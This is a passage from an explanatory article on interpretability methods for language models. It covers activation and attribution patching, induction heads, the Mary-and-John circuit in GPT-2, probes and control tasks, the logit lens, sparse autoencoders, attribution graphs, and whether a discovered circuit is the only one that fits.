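Activation patching is an architecture-centric method, but it requires a second, counterfactual prompt, and the result concerns only what differs between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version finds those that deal with the language. Neither comparison would reveal a component that does the same thing for both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

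Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. In "Mary and John … John", the answer is "Mary", the first name. In "Mary and John … Mary", the answer is "John", the second name, so both the correct name and its position change. In "John and Mary … Mary", the answer is also "John", but it is still the first name, so patching from this prompt would miss any head that carries only the position.

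An edit that changes several things causes the opposite problem, because patching finds components that respond to any of them. For instance, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a preferred answer and a rejected one as its two inputs. These may differ in length, tone and accuracy, so a large effect doesn't show which difference the component responds to. Inputs unlike normal text can also cause problems, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted prompts that resemble ordinary ones.

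### The gradient shortcut

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 patched runs, and testing each head at each position takes many more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from one backward pass. For a component with activity h, the estimated change in the output is

(h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>original</sub>) · (gradient of the output with respect to h)

where h<sub>source</sub> is the activity the researcher would copy in. Like other gradient methods, this can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and its score for "Mary" is 7 higher than its score for "John". The weight on "Mary" is then 0.999, and its gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is only about 0.0009. If the gap in the other run is −7, the estimated change in the weight is −14 × 0.0009, or about −0.01. The true change is almost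 −1.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, likewise warn that gradient methods can miss components that have a real effect. They instead train a score for every component by repeatedly choosing how many components to leave intact, patching the rest and adjusting the scores to preserve the original answer. This takes more compute than a single backward pass, but accounts for how components act together. A reasonable compromise is to use attribution patching to choose candidates and then patch each one, though this won't find components that attribution patching missed.

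### Induction heads

The best-known example of a head with an identified mechanism is the induction head, which continues repeated text such as "ABABA". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works with a head in an earlier layer:

1. At each position, the earlier head copies information about the previous token. The vector at "B" then includes the information that "A" came just before.
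2. At the latest "A", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "preceded by A", so the head attends to "B".
3. The head copies "B" to the output, which raises its score as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that following token's score. Because the sequence is random, the model can't succeed by having learned common phrases.

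Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions using the text it has already processed. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models that contain only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. Induction heads normally require at least two layers, and one-layer models didn't show the usual jump in in-context learning during training. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, the jump appeared there too. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, because they had not tested the effect of removing heads from those models.

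### Which heads drive in-context learning?

"In-context learning" more often refers to a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so the model could no longer infer the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

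Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But induction heads and function vector heads are related, since a typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. When they kept the top 2% of function vector heads and removed only other induction heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

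They got a different result with the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Model size also matters, since in the smallest model the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples.

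This is strong evidence that function vector heads matter for learning from examples, but weaker evidence that induction heads don't. Yin and Steinhardt kept the function vector heads intact when they removed induction heads, so the function vector heads might have compensated.

### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that can contribute to a single prediction, and sorted them into seven groups. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They did this with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later component.

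| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and also signal its position |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
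| Name movers | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Attention weights were useful here only in combination with other tests. The name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to "John", which shows that the S-inhibition heads control the name movers' attention.

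Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight of these heads with the largest effect. Four already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the rest behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this. Compensation is often less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original component would still have a detectable effect.

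### How complete is the circuit?

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance without including everything the model uses.

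Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something important. The analysis also leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are removed. It remains unclear whether another circuit could explain the behaviour equally well.

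Negative heads complicate such measurements because leaving them out makes a circuit look better. Arora and colleagues' method leads a 2025 benchmark that includes the Mary and John task, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model would score about 1, so the selected components favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure based on how often the circuit favours the right answer.

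The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. As they admit, someone could have found this weakness without knowing about the circuit.

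### One head, several roles

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", an induction head would be expected to attend to "went" and predict it as the next word. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, this had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

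In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies repeated random tokens and also attends to the matching words when the model translates between English, French and German. Another head handles lists in which each line is labelled with a number that depends on its pattern, such as 0 for a line with a month and an animal. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern, even when the words differ. Conversely, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that look like induction heads on prompts with examples but not on repeated random tokens.

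Attention heads can also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, but no induction heads began as function vector heads. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions at the end of training and only appear to have switched.

A head's behaviour can vary this much because, although it always applies the same matrices, what its queries match and what it copies depend on the vectors it receives from earlier layers. If those layers represent an English word and its French translation similarly, a head that matches repeated words may also match translations. So "induction head" and "name mover" are best understood as descriptions of what a head does on certain prompts. An ablation on those prompts can't show that the head is unimportant elsewhere, or that removing it would affect only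 the behaviour in its name.

Patching can show that a head's output affects the prediction, and path patching can show which later heads carry that effect. Neither method shows what information the output contains. The S-inhibition heads, for example, could have reduced attention to "John" by passing on the name or its position. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to find that the heads pass on both, and that position has the larger effect.

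## What do layers and internal representations tell us?

Researchers can study the vectors a head reads and writes to find out what information it passes on. In GPT-2 small, a word's representation at a given layer is a list of 768 numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own. Most methods for decoding these lists look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers that correspond to some property of the text.

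### Probes

A probe predicts a property of the input from a representation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of GPT-2 small represents parts of speech.

1. She runs the model on sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and saves the vector for each word at layer 6.
2. She trains a classifier on these vectors and labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum.
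3. She tests the probe on new sentences and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

If a probe predicts a property from a layer's activations much better than guessing would, the property is readable at that layer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a large catalogue of what models represent, from sentence length to grammatical roles.

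A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and the rest of the network outputs a. A probe can read b perfectly, even though setting b to 0 for every input wouldn't change the output. A probe for a would be just as accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy which of the two numbers the network uses.

### Control tasks

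A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises individual words can memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every distinct word a random label, so "cat" might always have label 7 and "dog" label 31. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task.

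The table shows their results for ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and its greater capacity to memorise could easily explain the difference.

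A high score on random labels can come from the representations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for properties instead of training a separate classifier, and this method still got 74% of random labels right. The representations identify the words, which is most of what the random task requires.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which representations from a model's written reasoning will help it when patched into another run. Representations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a representation's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better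 than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the property. In the example with two numbers, a probe for b would easily pass, since b is in the representation.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing a property and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it relied on from every representation. For a direction w of length 1, this turns a representation x into

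x − (w · x)w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered representations. Since removing any direction might do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where its word accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

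| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Basic part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
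| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. They found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much erasing that property affects performance, although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

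The results for parts of speech are convincing because removing random directions reduced accuracy much less. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as it usually is during BERT's training, erasing grammatical relations and removing random directions each reduced accuracy to 4.7%. In that setting, erasing phrase boundaries also reduced accuracy slightly, by about one percentage point.

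Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose a and b have the same value for 90% of inputs, and the network still outputs only a. After the researcher erases b, a new probe can guess it from a with 90% accuracy, so the procedure erases a as well. This ruins the output and makes b appear important. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and let it adapt, to see whether its performance recovered. In this example, the network would recover 90% of its correct outputs by using b in place of a, so the check could also be misleading.

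Redundancy can cause the opposite error if the network stores the same information twice and the researcher erases only one copy. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. Training a new probe after the ablation at least shows whether a readable copy remains.

### The logit lens

GPT-2 small makes its prediction by rescaling the final vector and multiplying it by an output matrix, which gives a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For layer ℓ, the scores are

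W<sub>U</sub> · norm(h<sub>ℓ</sub>)

where W<sub>U</sub> is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling step. Suppose that for the prompt about Mary and John, "Mary" ranks 5,000th after layer 3, 40th after layer 8 and first after layer 10. These ranks are invented, but a researcher who found them would look for the responsible heads in layers 9 and 10.

The logit lens needs no labels or training, so it can't memorise anything. It is also more closely connected to the output than a probe is. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever the lens detects there reaches the final vector unless later layers cancel it.

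However, a layer can store information in a form that the output matrix doesn't use. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers, layer 5 stores the answer in the second, and layer 6 copies it to the first. The logit lens then shows nothing at layer 5, although the answer is already there. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, would find the answer at layer 5 because it uses a transformation trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. But because it is trained, it can, like a probe, pick up information that merely correlates with that prediction.

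### What a layer curve can show

Researchers often repeat a measurement at every layer and plot the results as a curve. In 2025, Skean and colleagues compared layers on 32 text tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones, and found that representations from the middle of a network often worked better than those from the end. This is plausibly because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token and discard information useful for other tasks.

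In the same year, Csordás and colleagues studied how much models gain from being deep. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half. Skipping second-half layers also affected later computation and the prediction much less. If models solved problems with many steps by combining intermediate results layer by layer, they should use the later layers more for such problems, but the researchers found no evidence of this. They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that deeper models mostly spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

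These experiments include interventions, so they provide better evidence of what the model uses than a curve of probe accuracy does. But skipping one layer at a time can underestimate each layer's importance if other layers compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

A curve of probe accuracy across layers also may not show where a network computes or uses a property. A property that layer 4 computes and layer 6 uses may remain readable in the residual stream up to layer 12. A rise in the curve may mean that a layer computed the property, or only that it converted the property into a form the probe can read. Which layer ranks higher can also depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 and 26.0). They suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first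 layer just because individual words are easier to identify there.

### The dispute over patching a direction

Instead of erasing a direction, researchers can patch it by copying only that part of a representation from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that the output can change as expected even when the direction doesn't represent the property.

Suppose a network receives x, which is +1 or −1, and represents it as three numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always 0, so the output equals the third number, x. The first number also equals x, but it has no effect on the output.

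A patch can also use the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. For x = −1 the representation is (−1, 0, −1), and for x = +1 it is (1, 0, 1). Patching this direction from the x = +1 run into the x = −1 run raises both numbers by 1 and gives (0, 1, −1). The output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as if x had been +1. This direction therefore appears to be where the network represents x, but the patch did not change the third number. Because the first number varies with x, patching the combined direction moved the second number away from 0, which never happens in normal use. Patching either of these two numbers alone would not have changed the output.

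Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models, including in the task with Mary and John. They think the method can still be useful, and give an example from the same task where it works because earlier research on the circuit had shown where to look.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with moving the field forward.

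Part of this disagreement is about what an explanation should do. The patched direction in the example works perfectly for controlling the output, but it is wrong as a description of how the network normally computes that output. A researcher who wants such a description should at least check whether the patched values occur in ordinary runs, and whether the effect survives without the part of the direction that does not affect the output.

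### Sparse autoencoders

Probing, erasing and patching all require someone to choose a property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for directions in a layer's activations without using labels. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept having its own direction. These directions can overlap because only a few concepts are active at once.

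An SAE tries to recover these directions. It converts a representation x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are 0, and then rebuilds x:

z = f(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The function f sets small values to 0. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is a penalty on the total activity in z. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active units. Each unit is an SAE feature, and its column in W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction it adds to x̂. Researchers usually name a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly.

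A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild a representation perfectly and still find the wrong features. Suppose the model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "asleep" as (0, 1), and combines them into (3, 4) for a sleeping cat. An SAE could rebuild this as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second. It could also rebuild it exactly as 5 times a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). The sparsity penalty is lower for the second version because its total activity is 5 instead of 7.

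*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each sparse autoencoder design has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, so different designs recover different concepts from the same model.

### Sanity checks on sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and generated each data point by adding together about 20 of them. As in real models, some features were much more common than others. The most common appeared in about one in 16 data points, and the rarest in one in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features in total and active at once.

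All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data (always guessing the average would explain 0%). But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. The artificial features were independent of each other, which is unrealistic, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with related features.

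Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which one part stayed random or nearly random. They used three standard tests besides the error in rebuilding the representation:

- **Interpretability:** One language model describes an SAE feature from the texts that activate it. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts will activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5.
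- **Probing:** A classifier uses the single most relevant SAE feature to predict something about a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes. Guessing would again score 0.5.
- **Editing:** Researchers swap selected SAE features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

The partly random versions nearly matched the fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, each comparison uses whichever partly random version did best on that test. In the full results for one design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the partly random and fully trained versions look less closely matched.

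| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single partly random version matched the trained SAE on everything. Across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

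The partly random versions also learned more than their names suggest, because training could still adjust the parts that were not frozen. In the version that did best at editing, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of closely matching a given true feature. But it can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and that could be enough to be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

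The tests themselves can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests repeatedly on one SAE and found that probing scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, and it was not statistically significant even though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained and random SAEs. Chanin also found that two other common tests can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains.

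Good scores also don't mean that another SAE would find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, many test scores were similar, but only 2% of the features closely matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. They cite earlier work showing that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, although as a group the features cover similar parts of the space.

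### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting SAEs. A stronger defence, made in *Position* (2025), is that the negative results mostly concern tasks where the concept is known in advance, such as detecting a chosen property. A researcher can train a probe directly for those tasks, whereas SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable, but checks are still needed because a researcher who finds an unexpected feature has no list of true features to compare it with.

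Some newer evidence favours trained SAEs. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for the single unit that best detects each of many attributes of clinical trials, as measured by F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best SAE features averaged 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. SAE features scored above 0.5 for 58 attributes, and random directions for only 19. But when classifiers combined many units to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE's advantage over random directions was only 1.8 percentage points and might have been due to chance. So individual SAE features seem to match human concepts better, even if the full set of features contains little extra information.

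Another dispute concerns untrained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE features from transformers with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. A comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a reply from several interpretability researchers, who accept the result but attribute part of it to the automated scoring.

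This result is also to be expected because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word without the network having learned anything about it. SAE features therefore partly describe the input text, even though SAEs are an architecture-centric method. The best evidence that a feature is part of the model's computation is that changing it in the original model changes the output in the expected way.

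### Attribution graphs

SAEs describe what a representation contains, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for tracing these steps at Anthropic. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the output of the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the predicted output is

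ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>

where a<sub>k</sub> lists the activities of the features that read from layer k.

Using these predictions instead of the real MLP blocks gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

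To study one prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the predicted MLP output differs from the real one, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of each connection is its source's activity times a fixed weight. For example, using invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from error terms, for a total of 3. Removing the less influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explanation.

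In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path in the original model, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

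The same approach can show at which word a model uses some information. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. Changing them there affected the last word of the couplet, but changing them at other positions did not. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half the poems they studied.

These interventions matter because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graphs and the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. When they changed the activity in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders,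 so it isn't clear how far their criticism of SAEs applies here.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from, so any path that reaches one stops there. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the rest ended in error terms. The problem can be much worse with unusual prompts. When a user asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

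The graphs also leave out how the model computes where to attend, because they fix the attention weights. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" appears in the output because it appeared earlier, but omits the induction head that located the name. A graph for the prompt about Mary and John would have the same gap, since most of that circuit consists of heads that control where other heads attend.

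Finally, the features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them, so they group related features by hand, which takes time and judgement. A transcoder that spans layers also hides some of the model's real steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. Such chains would fit Csordás and colleagues' view that models spread similar computations over many layers.

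### Costs and access

All of these methods require access to the model's internal activity, and patching or erasing part of a representation also requires the ability to change that activity. None requires the original training data. A linear probe needs labelled examples but very little computation, and the logit lens needs only the output matrix and a single run of the model.

SAEs and transcoders take more computation to train, but researchers can reuse them for any number of prompts. Korznikov and colleagues trained each single-layer SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on the faster H100 for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Someone then has to interpret each graph, which can contain hundreds of nodes even after pruning.

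Outside researchers can do this only for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for several popular open models. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can examine the graphs Anthropic has published for Claude 3.5 Haiku but can't make new ones or repeat the interventions.

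## Is the mechanism that a method finds the only one that fits?

A circuit can pass every test a researcher applies even when a different circuit would also pass. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence a method uses. Integrated Gradients can't identify a mechanism because it gives identical scores to networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, and training data attribution methods often rank different documents as most important. Architecture-centric methods might do better because they look inside the network.

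### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One XOR circuit computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
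| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network contains only one of these circuits, a researcher can tell which from its internal activity. But a network could have all four units. Suppose it adds "A or B", "A but not B" and "B but not A", subtracts "A and B", and outputs 1 if the total is above ½. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If a researcher deletes either circuit's pair of units, the other pair gives totals of 1 and 0, so the network still computes XOR. A search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour could therefore return either pair. Of the 16 possible sets of units, six would work, which are the two pairs and four larger sets.

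### Listing every candidate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as XOR and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tested two common strategies. In a circuit-first search, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then works out what each of its neurons computes. In an algorithm-first search, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, she patches those neurons and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after these changes.

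One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits that made no errors. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logical operations. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different matches to parts of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

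Many of these explanations probably differ only slightly. The circuit counts can include circuits with unnecessary neurons, just as four of the six working sets in the XOR example contain more units than they need. The test of interpretations uses only the activity that normal inputs produce. But the algorithm-first search used interventions and still accepted more than one algorithm.

### Alternative circuits in GPT-2

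Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the task with Mary and John. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. This gave two circuits that always ranked the right name above the wrong one, although they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either. When they compared 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

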